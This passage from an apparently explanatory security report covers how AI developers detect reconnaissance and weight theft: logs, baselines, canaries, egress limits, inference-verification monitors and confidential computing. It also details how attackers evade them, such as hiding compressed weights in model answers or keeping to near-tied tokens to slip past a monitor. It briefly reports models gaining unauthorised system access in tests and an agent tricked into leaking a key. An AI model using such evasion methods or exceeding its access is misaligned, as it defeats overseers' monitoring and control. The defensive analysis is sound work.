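An inventory doesn't record access, so it can't reveal reconnaissance by itself. But if a copy of the filter turns up in a folder where the inventory lists none, that is a reason to ask who made it. Inventories commonly miss copies on laptops, at contractors and on employees' private servers. They can also be wrong about what a system does. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), based on the security firm's investigations of break-ins during 2025, recommends checking regularly that critical systems produce the logs staff expect.

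### Read logs

A read log on a model store, dataset or code repository shows which account opened which file, when, and how much it copied. It is more useful if it also shows the machine and program used, and the task that justified the access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose tying access to a task for administrators, who would get extra privileges for a limited time and a stated reason, such as a numbered request.

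Defenders should look for an account that opens a filter's code, threshold and list of known failures without being assigned to work on the filter. At their third level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would mark every read that crosses from one compartment to another and raise an alert when someone repeatedly copies material from several compartments into one place. An attacker who needs a filter's weights from one team and its threshold from another would have to do something like this.

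RAND calls for logging all "sensitive interactions" from its second security level onwards. It defines these as direct access to the weights, code that can reach the weights, and code or settings that affect the system's security. This definition suits a report about stolen weights, but it omits training data and records of failures, so a developer worried about white-box attacks needs to log access to those as well.

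Even a complete read log misses some reads. Developers usually clone a repository, copying all of it to their own machine, before they start work. The server records only the clone, so the log doesn't show whether the person later opened the threshold file. Intruders can also copy files without going through the operating system. Mandiant describes attackers who target the software that runs many virtual computers on one physical machine. They clone a whole virtual disk and extract what they want, without touching the operating system inside or its security controls.

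Some intruders erase the logs. Mandiant advises companies to send log entries to a central store immediately and to raise an alarm when a machine unexpectedly stops sending them. RAND's second security level calls for a store that accepts new entries but no edits, and the fourth calls for hardware protection of the logs, such as a link that carries data in only one direction.

### Log-ins and tokens

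Identity logs record who logged in, from which device and location, which tokens a service issued, and where those tokens were used. Suspicious patterns include a token from one service being used at another, an account appearing in two distant places within an hour, and a new connection between a coding agent and a private repository. Hacktron AI's researchers produced the first pattern when they used forum tokens on ChatGPT. An alert would have required someone to decide in advance that forum tokens should not be used there.

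Kutscher (2026) reports in *M-Trends 2026* that attackers collect long-lived tokens and session cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in. Some break into a software supplier, steal the keys stored there and use them to enter its customers' systems. Kutscher, who heads Mandiant's consulting business, recommends watching for suspicious use of the tokens that connect outside services. For an AI developer, these include the tokens of every tool that can read its code.

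Identity logs are least effective against insiders who use their own accounts. They also provide little evidence when an intruder works through an employee's laptop during normal hours. According to Mandiant, some intruders stay for more than a year, often by using legitimate credentials rather than their own malware.

### Behaviour baselines

A baseline is a statistical description of what an account normally does. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend baselines for people, for critical systems and for service accounts, which programs use to log in to other programs. The security team gets an alert when an account takes a new route into a compartment, suddenly reads much more than usual or makes unusual administrative changes.

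An intruder can stay below the limit by reading a little at a time. RAND recommends adding up each user's activity over many small sessions, and the activity of all users together, to catch the same trick in queries to a model. A company can do the same with file reads.

Baselines work best for service accounts. A backup program that opens the same folders every night would stand out if it started reading test reports at noon. Researchers are harder to baseline because they change projects, and their first week on a new one can look like an intruder exploring. AI agents are harder still because they may open five files for one task and 5,000 for the next. In a case Mandiant investigated, malware called QUIETVAULT used an AI tool already installed on the victim's machine to find and steal access tokens for code repositories. A file log might have shown only a familiar tool running under a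 familiar account. Mandiant therefore recommends setting separate baselines for such tools and watching for unusual prompts as well as unusual file reads.

A baseline also can't reveal a change in someone who was hostile from the start. North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities, start building a normal-looking history on their first day. A more patient insider than Linwei Ding could read slightly more widely each month until the baseline included the files they wanted.

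RAND's fourth security level requires every communication with the weight store to match one of a few well-understood uses, and anything else raises an alert. This is practical for a store with few users and narrow interfaces. RAND accepts that the approach may not be feasible for all of a company's systems, and it would probably work badly for research code, where people do new things every day.

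### Two incidents at METR

AI companies give METR, whose staff helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, access to unreleased models and confidential information. On August 31, METR (2026) described two incidents in which outsiders targeted its own systems. It believes the outsiders reached no sensitive information in either incident.

In March, a researcher without sensitive access was running agents on a personal cloud server behind a Google log-in. A flaw in the largely AI-written application silently switched the log-in off, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server, got an agent to reveal the key to METR's account for public models, and used the key for about three weeks. This use would have cost about $600,000 if the model's developer had not given METR free credits.

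METR gives three reasons why nobody noticed sooner. Its evaluations normally use models heavily, and staff were used to strange error messages about usage limits, many of them spurious, from working with unreleased models. Not every user could see on its dashboard when requests were hitting those limits. And because the credits were free, spending had no natural ceiling, and there was no way to set one on that key.

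Abuse was much easier to spot at a smaller organisation. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* describes a team that usually paid $180 a month for Google's Gemini models and then ran up $82,000 in 48 hours, which one of its developers called "obvious abuse". The daily cost of about $41,000 was only modestly higher than METR's roughly $29,000, but it was almost 7,000 times the team's normal spending. Abuse is harder to spot at large AI developers, as it was at METR, because jobs that read an entire dataset or run a model all weekend are ordinary work there.

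In May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps for access to leading models. Staff saw the hackers systematically probing its public services, making heavy use of AI agents, and trying to trick employees into giving them access. METR switched off nearly all of those services, along with internal access to sensitive data, while it investigated.

Around the same time, a flaw in METR's public transcript viewer made unpublished evaluation data accessible. The database was supposed to cover only non-sensitive models, but METR had included some sensitive data by mistake. An independent researcher found the flaw and reported it. The hackers had tried the same entry point in passing, before METR knew about them. METR took it offline early in the investigation and put it back online a few days later without noticing the flaw, but the hackers did not try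 it again. METR found no sign that the hackers had discovered the flaw or read anything non-public.

Evaluation records from an unreleased model might show where it fails, so they are more relevant to white-box attacks than the stolen key was. METR learned of the hackers from a tip and of the flaw from an outsider, which suggests that its monitoring was weak at the time. Its logs still helped it judge afterwards whether anyone had read the exposed data. METR has since extended its logging of database queries and API use, started monitoring for unusual use of keys, added spending alerts where it can, and worked to remove uninformative alerts.

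### Jobs and notebooks

The scheduler, the program that assigns work to a training cluster's machines, can record who started each job, which code it ran, which data and checkpoint it loaded, and how many chips it used. If a job loads the production filter or an old checkpoint and belongs to no known experiment, someone should ask the job's owner about it.

The type of calculation is another clue. A job that loads a finished model, calculates gradients for hours and never saves a checkpoint looks more like a search for adversarial examples than like training. But red-team members and researchers who study how models work run such jobs routinely, so this clue is useful mainly for accounts outside those groups.

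Logs from the development environment don't cover an attacker who copies a small filter to a laptop and works there. A saved notebook may also omit commands that its owner ran and then deleted, unless the company captures each command separately. RAND warns that someone can copy a whole model by repeatedly running a program that reads out a single weight, so a company has to add up what an account extracts over many jobs. Staff also tend to trust activity that comes from an approved job, as OpenAI's staff did after the ExploitGym alert in June.

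### False alarms

All of these logs produce far more honest entries than hostile ones. Suppose that staff and programs make 1,000,000 reads a day and that 5 of them are an intruder's. A detector that flags 80 percent of the intruder's reads and only 0.1 percent of the honest ones seems very accurate. On an average day it yields 4 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones:

P(intruder | alert) = (0.8 × 5) / (0.8 × 5 + 0.001 × 999,995) ≈ 0.4 percent

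If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the company needs about 21 people working eight hours a day to check them all. If it has time for only 50 alerts, chosen at random, the chance that they include at least one of the 4 true ones is a little under one in five, so someone who comes once will probably go undetected. If someone reads five files every day for a week, the chance that an analyst checks at least one of those reads rises to more than three in four, though the analyst would still have to recognise it.

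The 80 percent figure is also an average over many intruders. Five reads from one account tend to look alike, so a detector that classifies the first as normal may classify the other four the same way.

A developer can improve these odds by changing what the detector examines. The table compares the first case with two others that have the same detection and false alarm rates. In one, the detector checks each of 5,000 accounts once a day, and the intruder uses one of them. In the other, it checks only the 2,000 daily reads of a short list of sensitive files, including all 5 reads by the intruder.

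| What the detector judges | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every read | 4 | 1,000 | 0.4% |
| Each account, once a day | 0.8 | 5 | 14% |
| Reads of listed files only | 4 | 2 | 67% |

A detector that judges whole accounts may miss five odd reads among two hundred ordinary ones, so it might not keep its 80 percent success rate. Watching a short list of files depends on the inventory, and intruders who find an unlisted copy of the filter will raise no alert. The short list still seems better for detecting reconnaissance, because few files would help someone attack a deployed model and the company can name most of them.

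A company can also automatically clear alerts for reads that match an open work request. If 95 percent of the flagged legitimate reads match one, and none of the intruder's do, the 1,000 false alerts fall to 50. An insider can get around this by opening a request or volunteering for the work.

Reducing the number of alerts risks missing important ones, because some of them look minor. Mandiant reports that criminal groups often divide the work, with one group getting in and another doing the damage. The median time between the first group's entry and the hand-over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant therefore advises companies to treat even routine malware alerts as urgent. An AI developer with limited staff could sensibly start with alerts on accounts that can reach the listed files.

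### Canaries

A canary is a decoy file, credential or record that no legitimate task uses, so almost any access to it is suspicious. This avoids most of the base-rate problem. RAND gives the example of a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that employees are not allowed to use. That decoy is suited to catching thieves. To detect reconnaissance, a company might prefer a fake threshold file, a fake report of known failures, or a fake access token left in a settings file.

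Suppose that 1 percent of the files are decoys and an intruder opens files at random. The chance of touching at least one decoy is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

where n is the number of files opened. For 100 files it is 63 percent, but for 10 files it is only about 10 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of catching the intruder, the company would need them to open about 300 files. Canaries therefore work better against someone who searches widely than against someone who wants one number and leaves.

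A well-informed insider is better at avoiding decoys than an intruder who opens files at random. The insider knows the names of real projects, which files colleagues discuss and which ones the product's code refers to, while a decoy may have no edit history and no mention anywhere else. An insider who recognises and avoids nine decoys in ten can open 100 files with about the same risk of opening a decoy as a random intruder who opens 10. An outsider can learn some of this by first reading the staff's messages. RAND would keep most employees from knowing which decoys exist, but the people who place them would still know.

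Where decoy files are placed matters more than how many there are. If a folder contains the real threshold file and one convincing decoy, an intruder who can't tell them apart has an even chance of setting off the alarm by opening one file, and will certainly set it off by opening both. The decoy has to fool an attacker without confusing the engineers who use the folder, but the more realistic it is, the more often an engineer will open it by mistake.

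An intruder who has an AI agent search 1,000 random files will almost certainly open a decoy. But a backup program or an employee's coding assistant indexing the codebase may also open one. A company can exempt these programs, but an intruder who takes one over can then read the decoys without raising an alarm.

A false threshold could also provide a warning later. Suppose a filter blocks everything that scores above 0.5, but the decoy gives the limit as 0.7. An attacker who believes the decoy may design messages that score just under 0.7. The filter will block them, and a cluster of messages with those scores would suggest that somebody has read the decoy.

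Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend a similar method at their fourth level. The company gives different people slightly different versions of a document, such as a training recipe with one setting changed, and watches for a version to appear outside the company. Copies can also carry a marker unique to each user. These methods identify the source of a leak after it has happened, if the company sees the leaked copy. Changing values is a poor way to protect a filter's threshold, because the engineers who maintain the filter need the correct number.

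Experts disagree about whether decoys are worth the effort. RAND includes them from its third level onwards but notes that many experts believe they are ineffective. The calculations here support using decoys only in the folders an attacker would most want to read.

### Threat hunting

Threat hunters search for intruders without waiting for an alarm. Mandiant recommends ranking records of permitted activity to find outliers. A hunter might list everyone who opened a filter's threshold file in the past year and find forty engineers who open it every week and one finance account that opened it once. An automatic baseline for that account could have missed this if people in finance regularly open files that are new to them.

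RAND's third level calls for continuous human review of a sample of sensitive interactions and frequent searches for signs of a break-in. In the example with 2,000 daily reads of listed files, a reviewer who checks 100 at random has about a 23 percent chance of seeing at least one of the intruder's 5 reads. Detection is far from certain, but an insider who knows how the automatic detectors work can't use that knowledge to avoid a random check.

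Colleagues notice things that logs don't record. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report which found that people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 percent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking information. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compulsory holidays and job rotation at the fourth level, partly because the person who takes over may discover something odd. These measures wouldn't reveal someone who reads one file as part of their usual job.

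Threat hunters look only for methods they can imagine. They also need broad access to do this work, which makes them attractive to anyone recruiting an insider.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

Dwell time is the time between an intruder's entry and discovery. In the break-ins that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and also for North Korean IT workers. Intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that attackers install on network devices that ordinary security software does not cover, lasted an average of 393 days.

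The overall median is too optimistic for reconnaissance because it includes ransomware, where attackers want their victims to know about them. The attackers themselves told the victim in 44 percent of ransomware cases, compared with 14 percent across all types of break-in. Across all types, organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52 percent of cases, up from 43 percent in 2024, and outside parties told them in 34 percent. Somebody preparing an attack on a model won't announce the break-in, so the espionage figure is a better guide, although it too leaves out intrusions that nobody has found.

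Many companies delete their logs after 90 days. In an espionage case of median length, logs from the first 32 days would be gone when the investigation began. In an average BRICKSTORM case, logs from the first ten months would be gone. The intruder may have explored the network and read the small files during that early period. Google could trace Ding's uploads back 19 months because it still had the records. Kutscher and Mandiant recommend keeping logs in a central store for well beyond 90 days.

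These figures come from more than 16 industries and aren't specific to AI development environments. RAND's levels are based on expert judgement and don't provide a measured detection rate either. Individual cases, such as METR's three weeks and Google's 19 months, show that detection can be slow, but they don't show how often it succeeds.

A developer can test how well its own monitoring works. RAND's third level includes a red team with employee credentials, and Mandiant recommends timing how long the security staff take to detect and respond to such a team. In a very small test for reconnaissance, a tester could log in as an ordinary employee, open the filter's threshold and its list of known failures once, copy nothing else, and see whether anyone asks why.

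## Monitoring what leaves the network

An intruder who finds a useful file usually still has to get it out. Even if nobody questioned why the file was read, the company may notice the transfer, so the network boundary provides a second test of the fourth premise. Egress is data that leaves a network. An egress limit caps how much can leave in a given time, and egress monitoring records how much left, from which machine and to what address.

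### Size and transfer time

A file of S bytes takes 8S/r seconds to send at r bits per second. The table lists this time for four items an intruder might want.

| Item | Size | At 1 gigabit a second | At 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a large model | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
| Content filter | 2 gigabytes | 16 seconds | 4.4 hours |
| First bits of ResNet-18's weights, as in DeepSteal | 1.2 megabytes | 0.01 seconds | 10 seconds |
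| Configuration file | 100 kilobytes | Under 0.001 seconds | 0.8 seconds |

An attacker could steal the large model overnight at the faster rate, but the slower rate would require three months of continuous sending, giving the security team that long to investigate the connection.

A company that serves customers cannot hold all its outgoing traffic to a megabit a second, because the model's answers leave through the same boundary. The cap has to be higher than the legitimate traffic, and a thief can use the difference. Suppose the servers send 1,000 gigabytes of answers a day and the cap allows 1 percent more. A thief could then take 10 gigabytes a day, enough to copy the large model in 100 days, the filter in under five hours and the configuration file in less than a second. If legitimate traffic falls by a fifth at weekends and the cap stays the same, a thief could take 420 gigabytes over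 the two days, or more than two-fifths of the model. A good cap therefore has to follow demand closely.

Egress limits protect weights because weights are large. They do almost nothing to protect small items such as a threshold, a list of known failures or a labelling guide, which may be all an attacker needs to plan an attack on a filter. To delay a 100-kilobyte file by one day, a company would have to limit its outgoing traffic to about 9 bits a second, roughly one typed character per second, and nobody could work under that limit.

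For small files, the destination and the content are better clues than the volume of traffic. A company can let its training machines connect only to approved addresses, and raise an alarm the first time one tries to reach any other. It can also scan outgoing files for labelled or known documents. Copying text into new documents, as Linwei Ding did, can get around such a scan, and so can encrypting the file. Neither measure detects an employee who memorises a threshold, because nothing crosses the network.

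### Anthropic's controls

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced egress limits for the systems that hold its model weights, along with the release of Claude Opus 4. The company called the limits preliminary and more experimental than its other new measures, and gave no figure for them. It expected to lower them over time until an intruder who had already compromised much of its network would find it very difficult to remove the weights before someone noticed. It said that introducing the limits had forced it to find out how data was leaving its systems, and that this had helped it detect and respond to attacks. That benefit may extend to small files, because a company that knows its normal connections can recognise a strange one.

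The egress limits were still in place in February 2026, when Anthropic listed them first among ten notable controls in a risk report. Anthropic said they made stealing "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary for security professionals, reports that the limits were again among the ten controls in the company's next report. It adds that Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so outsiders can't tell whether the egress limits have a known gap.

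Anthropic designed these protections mainly against criminals, corporate spies and employees without access to the weights. It excludes from their scope states that specifically target the company, and insiders who can get access to systems that process the weights. The excluded groups include the attackers with the most reason to prepare a white-box attack on a military or government system.

An egress limit also has to cover every route out of the network. Anthropic's models run on other companies' clouds as well as its own systems, and in 2025 it required those partners to have equivalent security. Its examples of required controls include access approval and audit logs but not egress limits. According to the August commentary, Anthropic expects its attack surface to grow as it adds computing power from providers with uneven security.

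Traffic sometimes leaves a network by a route nobody knew existed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models reached the internet because an outside firm had misconfigured the test environment. An egress limit on the model store wouldn't have applied to this traffic. In a later letter, Congressman Greg Casar's office asked Anthropic what period its review of 141,006 test runs covered, and whether it could now say that these three incidents were the only ones.

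A stricter alternative is an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the outside. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might eventually need one. In May 2026 it wrote in its safety roadmap that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October 19 it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its staff, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had put less work into the matching physical security. Isolation would stop an intruder from sending files out over the internet, but people would still leave knowing what they had read.

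### Shrinking the weights first

A thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the model. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, studied how far this could go. Their intruder already controls a server that runs the model and can read its weights, but isn't in the building and can't leave with a disk. The company has limited outgoing traffic to what its users need, and it inspects the format of everything that leaves. The intruder therefore hides pieces of the weights in the model's answers to accounts they control. The theft takes

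T = M × c / (E × N × s) days

where M is the size of the model in bits, c the fraction of that size left after compression, E the number of bits each user receives a day, N the number of accounts, and s the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. If the company has a constant chance p of noticing on any day, the thief finishes unnoticed with probability (1 − p)ᵀ.

Brown and colleagues modelled a system with 1.8 trillion weights, or 3.6 terabytes. They allowed the thief up to 200,000 accounts and up to a tenth of each answer, and compressed the weights to 1/32 of their size. With the maximum values, the formula gives these times:

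| What an average user receives each day | Full weights | Compressed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The above and half an hour of speech | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| The above and half an hour of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The type of product matters even more than the compression. Adding video to a text service gives a thief almost 40,000 times as much room to send out stolen data. Brown and colleagues suggest running the language model on separate servers from those that produce images and sound, so that the machines holding its weights only need to send text.

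The extra time does little to protect a company that rarely notices intruders. Brown and colleagues set p, the daily chance of detection, at 0.1 percent. At that rate, a thief who needed 118 days to take the uncompressed weights would finish unnoticed 89 percent of the time. Mandiant's median of 122 days to discover an espionage intrusion would correspond to a p of about 0.6 percent, if the chance were the same every day. The thief would then succeed about half the time with the full weights and 98 percent of the time with the compressed ones. Compression therefore does the most harm to companies with reasonably good monitoring, because it leaves them much less time to detect the theft.

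The formula assumes that more activity doesn't make detection more likely, although 200,000 accounts working for one thief might well attract attention. It also leaves out the computing power needed to compress a huge model on a server the thief doesn't own.

### How much the compression costs

Developers compress models too, but they need the result to run quickly. A thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later. Brown and colleagues divided the weights into small groups, replaced each group with the closest pattern from a shared list, and then did the same with the remaining errors. They repaired the model by training it further on ordinary text.

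Their best result was on Qwen2-1.5B, a small model with 1.5 billion weights. They reduced it from 16 bits per weight to 1.15 and then trained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01 percent of what its developer had used. Its score fell from 56.5 to 54.9 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing gets about 25 percent. They call the compression 16-fold, though 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. A 14-fold reduction would cut the 93 days in the first table to less than 7.

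The score of a larger model, Qwen2-7B, fell much more, from 70.5 percent to 61.2 at 2.26 bits per weight and to 48.5 at about 1.5 bits. It had only a twentieth as much repair training, so the two models aren't directly comparable. The 32-fold compression in the table of times corresponds to half a bit per weight, which is slightly more compression than anything tested on MMLU. The small model scored 48.4 at 0.58 bits.

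The paper's claims of 100-fold or greater compression have weaker support. Brown and colleagues suggest 160-fold for Llama-3-70B because the compressed weights stayed numerically close to the originals, but they didn't run the full tests on the restored model. Larger models may well be easier to compress, as they argue, but a small average error in the weights doesn't guarantee that a model still works.

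A repaired copy also differs from the model in use. It may answer questions almost as well but have different weak points, and the study didn't test whether adversarial examples designed on such a copy fool the original. DeepSteal's results with partial weights suggest that many would, but the thief can't be certain, as they could be after rehearsing on an exact copy.

### Three defences in the weights themselves

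Brown and colleagues also tried to make the weights harder to steal. They first trained a small model so that the rows of its weight tables were less alike, which leaves a compression program fewer patterns to use. This made the model only 3 to 10 percent harder to compress, far too little to offset a 14-fold reduction.

Another defence is to change the weights at regular intervals without changing the model's answers, so that fragments stolen in different weeks no longer fit together. An attacker can undo much of this mathematically, because some properties of the weights stay constant through every change. In a test on a single layer, a few dozen training steps made the stolen layer useful again. Recovering a whole model was much harder, so the method may still delay an attacker somewhat.

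They had the most success with a watermark, a hidden code in the weights that records when and where a particular copy was made. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second, and they could still read it without errors after training the model on another 1.2 million tokens. The small model in the compression experiment received about 800 times as much training, and they didn't test the watermark against someone deliberately trying to remove it. A watermark can identify the source of a leak if the stolen model turns up, but someone who only rehearses attacks on a private copy has no reason to let anyone else see it.

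### Checking the answers for hidden data

If a thief has to hide the weights in a model's answers, the company can check the answers. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the server chooses one using random numbers generated from a starting number called the seed. If the company fixes the seed, a trusted second server can run the same prompt and should choose the same tokens. A compromised server that hides data in its choice of tokens will sometimes choose different ones.

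Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, used this to limit how much a thief can send without detection. For one model with 30 billion weights, they estimate that less than 0.5 percent of the traffic could still carry stolen data. In their example, a company sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day, so a thief could remove a one-terabyte model in about a day. With the check, the theft would take more than 200 days. The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate below 1 percent, but its list of contributions gives 0.01 percent, a large difference for a service with millions of users.

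False alarms are hard to avoid because even honest servers don't always produce identical outputs. Small rounding differences in the chips can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) reports at least one mismatch in 41 to 87 percent of honest answers, depending on the model, so an alarm for every mismatch would be useless.

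Their monitor instead collects weak evidence over many answers. It looks for mismatches where the two leading tokens weren't close to a tie, which rounding rarely explains. A running score starts at 1, and after each answer the monitor multiplies it by

1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ sets how strongly the monitor reacts. Suppose q is 0.1 and λ is 5. A suspicious answer multiplies the score by 5.5, and any other answer halves it. On honest traffic the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score has no tendency to grow. If a compromised server produces suspicious mismatches in half its answers, each pair of answers multiplies the score by about 2.75, and it passes 200 after about 11 answers.

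The real monitor raises the alarm when its score reaches 200. A score that doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever getting that high, however long the monitor runs. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5 percent for errors in estimating q, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1 percent. This guarantee holds only while the prompts, the model and the software resemble those used to estimate q. If a company's customers changed their habits, it would have to estimate q again.

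In all 1,000 simulated streams for each of four models, the monitor caught an attacker who didn't know the seed, usually within 6 to 14 answers. It never raised a false alarm. An attacker who knows the seed can keep to near-ties, where honest mismatches are common. The next table shows how often the monitor caught this second attacker within 250 answers, at the lowest and highest leak rates tested.

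| Model | Lowest rate, bits per token | Caught | Highest rate, bits per token | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0069 | 0% | 0.0357 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0103 | 5.6% | 0.0474 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.0096 | 0% | 0.0464 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0068 | 0% | 0.0304 | 0% |

The last two models send each token through only some of their parts. Their honest runs disagreed more often, which made the attacker harder to detect. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues suspect that this design amplifies rounding errors, but say four models are too few to establish it.

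In the same test, Rinberg's detector missed the attacker without the seed every time and raised an alarm on nearly all the honest streams. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Rinberg and colleagues classified single tokens without saying how a company should combine the results over time. So Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues chose to raise the alarm at the first token the detector classed as dangerous.

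Even the leaks that the new monitor missed are very slow. At 0.0304 bits per token, and assuming four tokens for every three words, leaking the compressed weights through the compression study's text-only service, with its 200,000 accounts, would take about 60 years. Leaking the configuration file would take about half an hour. Even without those accounts, the 250 answers in the experiment would have carried about 270 bytes, enough for several thresholds and a short note about where the filter fails. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that such leaks could still carry small secrets.

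Keri Warr, a researcher on both papers, works at Anthropic, which has begun to use the idea. By October 2026, Anthropic had a prototype that checked live answers against a specific set of weights. It had also started to sign all its internal token traffic so that software can detect changes in transit. The signatures had exposed one very rare, harmless fault.

These checks suit the machines that run a finished model, which do one predictable job. Activity in a development environment is much less predictable, because researchers download packages, upload results and send each other files all day. A second server cannot calculate what an engineer's email should contain.

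### Confidential computing

The defences so far assume that the intruder can already read the weights. Confidential computing is meant to prevent that, even on a machine the intruder controls. Companies routinely encrypt weights in storage and in transit, but a processor has to decrypt them to use them. On an ordinary server, someone who controls the operating system can then copy them from memory. A processor with a secure enclave sets aside a protected area that the operating system can't read, and encrypts any of its data held in main memory. Some graphics chips for AI offer similar protection.

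The owner of the weights also needs to know what software is running inside the enclave. In remote attestation, the processor calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key built into the chip. A separate key server compares the fingerprint with an approved list and releases the key that decrypts the weights only if they match. If an intruder replaced the model-serving program with one that copies the weights, the fingerprint would change and the server would not release the key. Memory encryption should also defeat an attack like DeepSteal, which would recover only scrambled bits.

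Enclaves have failed in practice. In 2018, researchers extracted the signing keys from Intel's enclaves, which let them impersonate a genuine enclave. Others have since done the same with inexpensive equipment attached to a server's memory. Manufacturers can fix some of these flaws, but they often don't promise protection against someone who can open the machine. The approved software can also have flaws. It handles the decrypted weights and has to send answers out, so an intruder who takes it over could still hide data in those answers.

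Even if the enclave keeps the weights secret, an intruder who controls the surrounding machine might also be able to send the model inputs and read its answers without appearing in the public service's query records. This would give them a private black box for rehearsing attacks, unless the enclave accepts only requests that another trusted system has signed.

The main difficulty with using confidential computing in a development environment is that the software changes constantly. Every edit changes the software's fingerprint, and somebody has to approve each new version. A research team may produce dozens a day, so approval would soon become a formality. Confidential computing works better for a finished model whose software rarely changes. It also can't protect thresholds, test reports and design notes from the engineers who have to read them, or from an intruder using one of their accounts.

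Outside the data centre, a device's owner may not be able to trust the chip. *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates a hardware modification that leaks a model's weights through ordinary Wi-Fi signals. The paper lists designing adversarial examples as one reason to steal them.

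## What to do once an intrusion is found

An operator who finds that an attacker has read a model's files can close the account the attacker used, but can't erase what the attacker learned. The fifth premise, that discovering the intrusion still helps, is true only if the attacker hasn't yet used that knowledge and the operator can change the system enough that the stolen files no longer describe it.

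### Why nobody can revoke stolen knowledge

Once an attacker has a copy of a model, the company can change only its own system, including the threshold, the filter, the weights, the input preprocessing, and what happens after the model makes a decision. It can disable a stolen password by changing it, because its own server checks the password. It cannot disable the copied model this way, because the attacker uses the copy to design adversarial examples on their own computer.

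The model's owner has to remove the intruder before installing a replacement model, or the intruder may copy that as well. In *Post-breach Recovery* (2022), a paper on recovering from model theft, Shan, Ding and colleagues assume that the owner moves the training data to an offline server after a breach and leaves only the new model on the exposed server.

Suppose that the attacker has a constant chance h of using the attack for the first time on any given day after the theft. If the operator takes D days to discover the theft and R days to respond, the response comes in time with probability

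(1 − h)^(D + R)

If h is 0.5 percent and the intrusion is discovered after 122 days, Mandiant's median for espionage intrusions, an operator who responds at once has a 54 percent chance of being in time. Taking two weeks to respond lowers that chance only to 51 percent, because most of the risk came before discovery. Against a hastier attacker, with h at 5 percent and discovery after 14 days, the same delay lowers the chance from 49 to 24 percent. The formula doesn't fit an adversary who saves the attack for one important occasion, in which case even a late response may be early enough. In every case, the operator should search past inputs for attacks that have already happened.

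### Thresholds and human review

Changing the threshold takes minutes and stops some attacks that have already been prepared, but it mostly just delays the attacker. In the spam filter example, the attacker's message starts with a score of 0.6 and must fall below zero to get through. Altering it by 0.065 per feature lowers the score to −0.05, which is enough. If the operator now blocks everything above −0.2, the filter stops that message. But an attacker who knows about the change needs to alter the message by only 0.08 per feature, and the stricter filter will also block more legitimate mail.

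Human reviewers are harder to fool with small pixel changes than models are. Comiter gives an example of how people and models can share the work. After the 2019 attack on mosques in New Zealand, Facebook's algorithms removed 1.2 million of the 1.5 million known uploads of the gunman's video, and the company used additional methods for the other 300,000.

Human review takes many people at scale. If users upload a million pictures a day and each takes ten seconds to check, the company needs about 350 people working eight hours a day. Checking a random 1 percent takes three or four people, but they would see only one attack in a hundred. Review works better for rare decisions where a mistake would be serious, such as opening a bank account. It doesn't work where nobody has time to step in, as Comiter points out about a driverless car that fails to see a stop sign. For such systems, the operator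 may have to restrict what the model can do, or switch it off, until a replacement is ready.

### Testing with the attacker's knowledge

The operator has the same files as the thief, so its own testers can design white-box attacks and see which work. One such test examined Magika, a Google model that identifies file types, which Gmail used to send attachments to the right malware scanner. Google had also published the model, and *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) found that the published weights were the ones Gmail used. Anyone could therefore attack Gmail's model with the same knowledge as an intruder who had copied it.

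The researchers, most of them at Google, looked for bytes they could change without breaking a file. By changing up to 13 of them, they made Magika misidentify 90 percent of files in all seven formats they tested. With Gmail's permission, they also sent a malicious PDF to their own account. Gmail delivered it, though they also had to remove the file's extension and get past older file-type checks. Google then replaced the model.

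An operator who knows which attacks work can judge how urgently the model needs replacing. Developers can also train the new model on the attacks they find, but this can reduce its accuracy on ordinary files. When Nasr and colleagues trained on changes of up to 10 bytes, that accuracy fell from 99 to 97 percent, and at 15 bytes it fell below 90. An attacker who changed more bytes than the training had covered succeeded almost every time.

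### How well old attacks work on a retrained model

A developer can retrain the same network on the same data from a different random starting point. The new weights will differ, but some of the old attacks will transfer. The table compares results from three studies.

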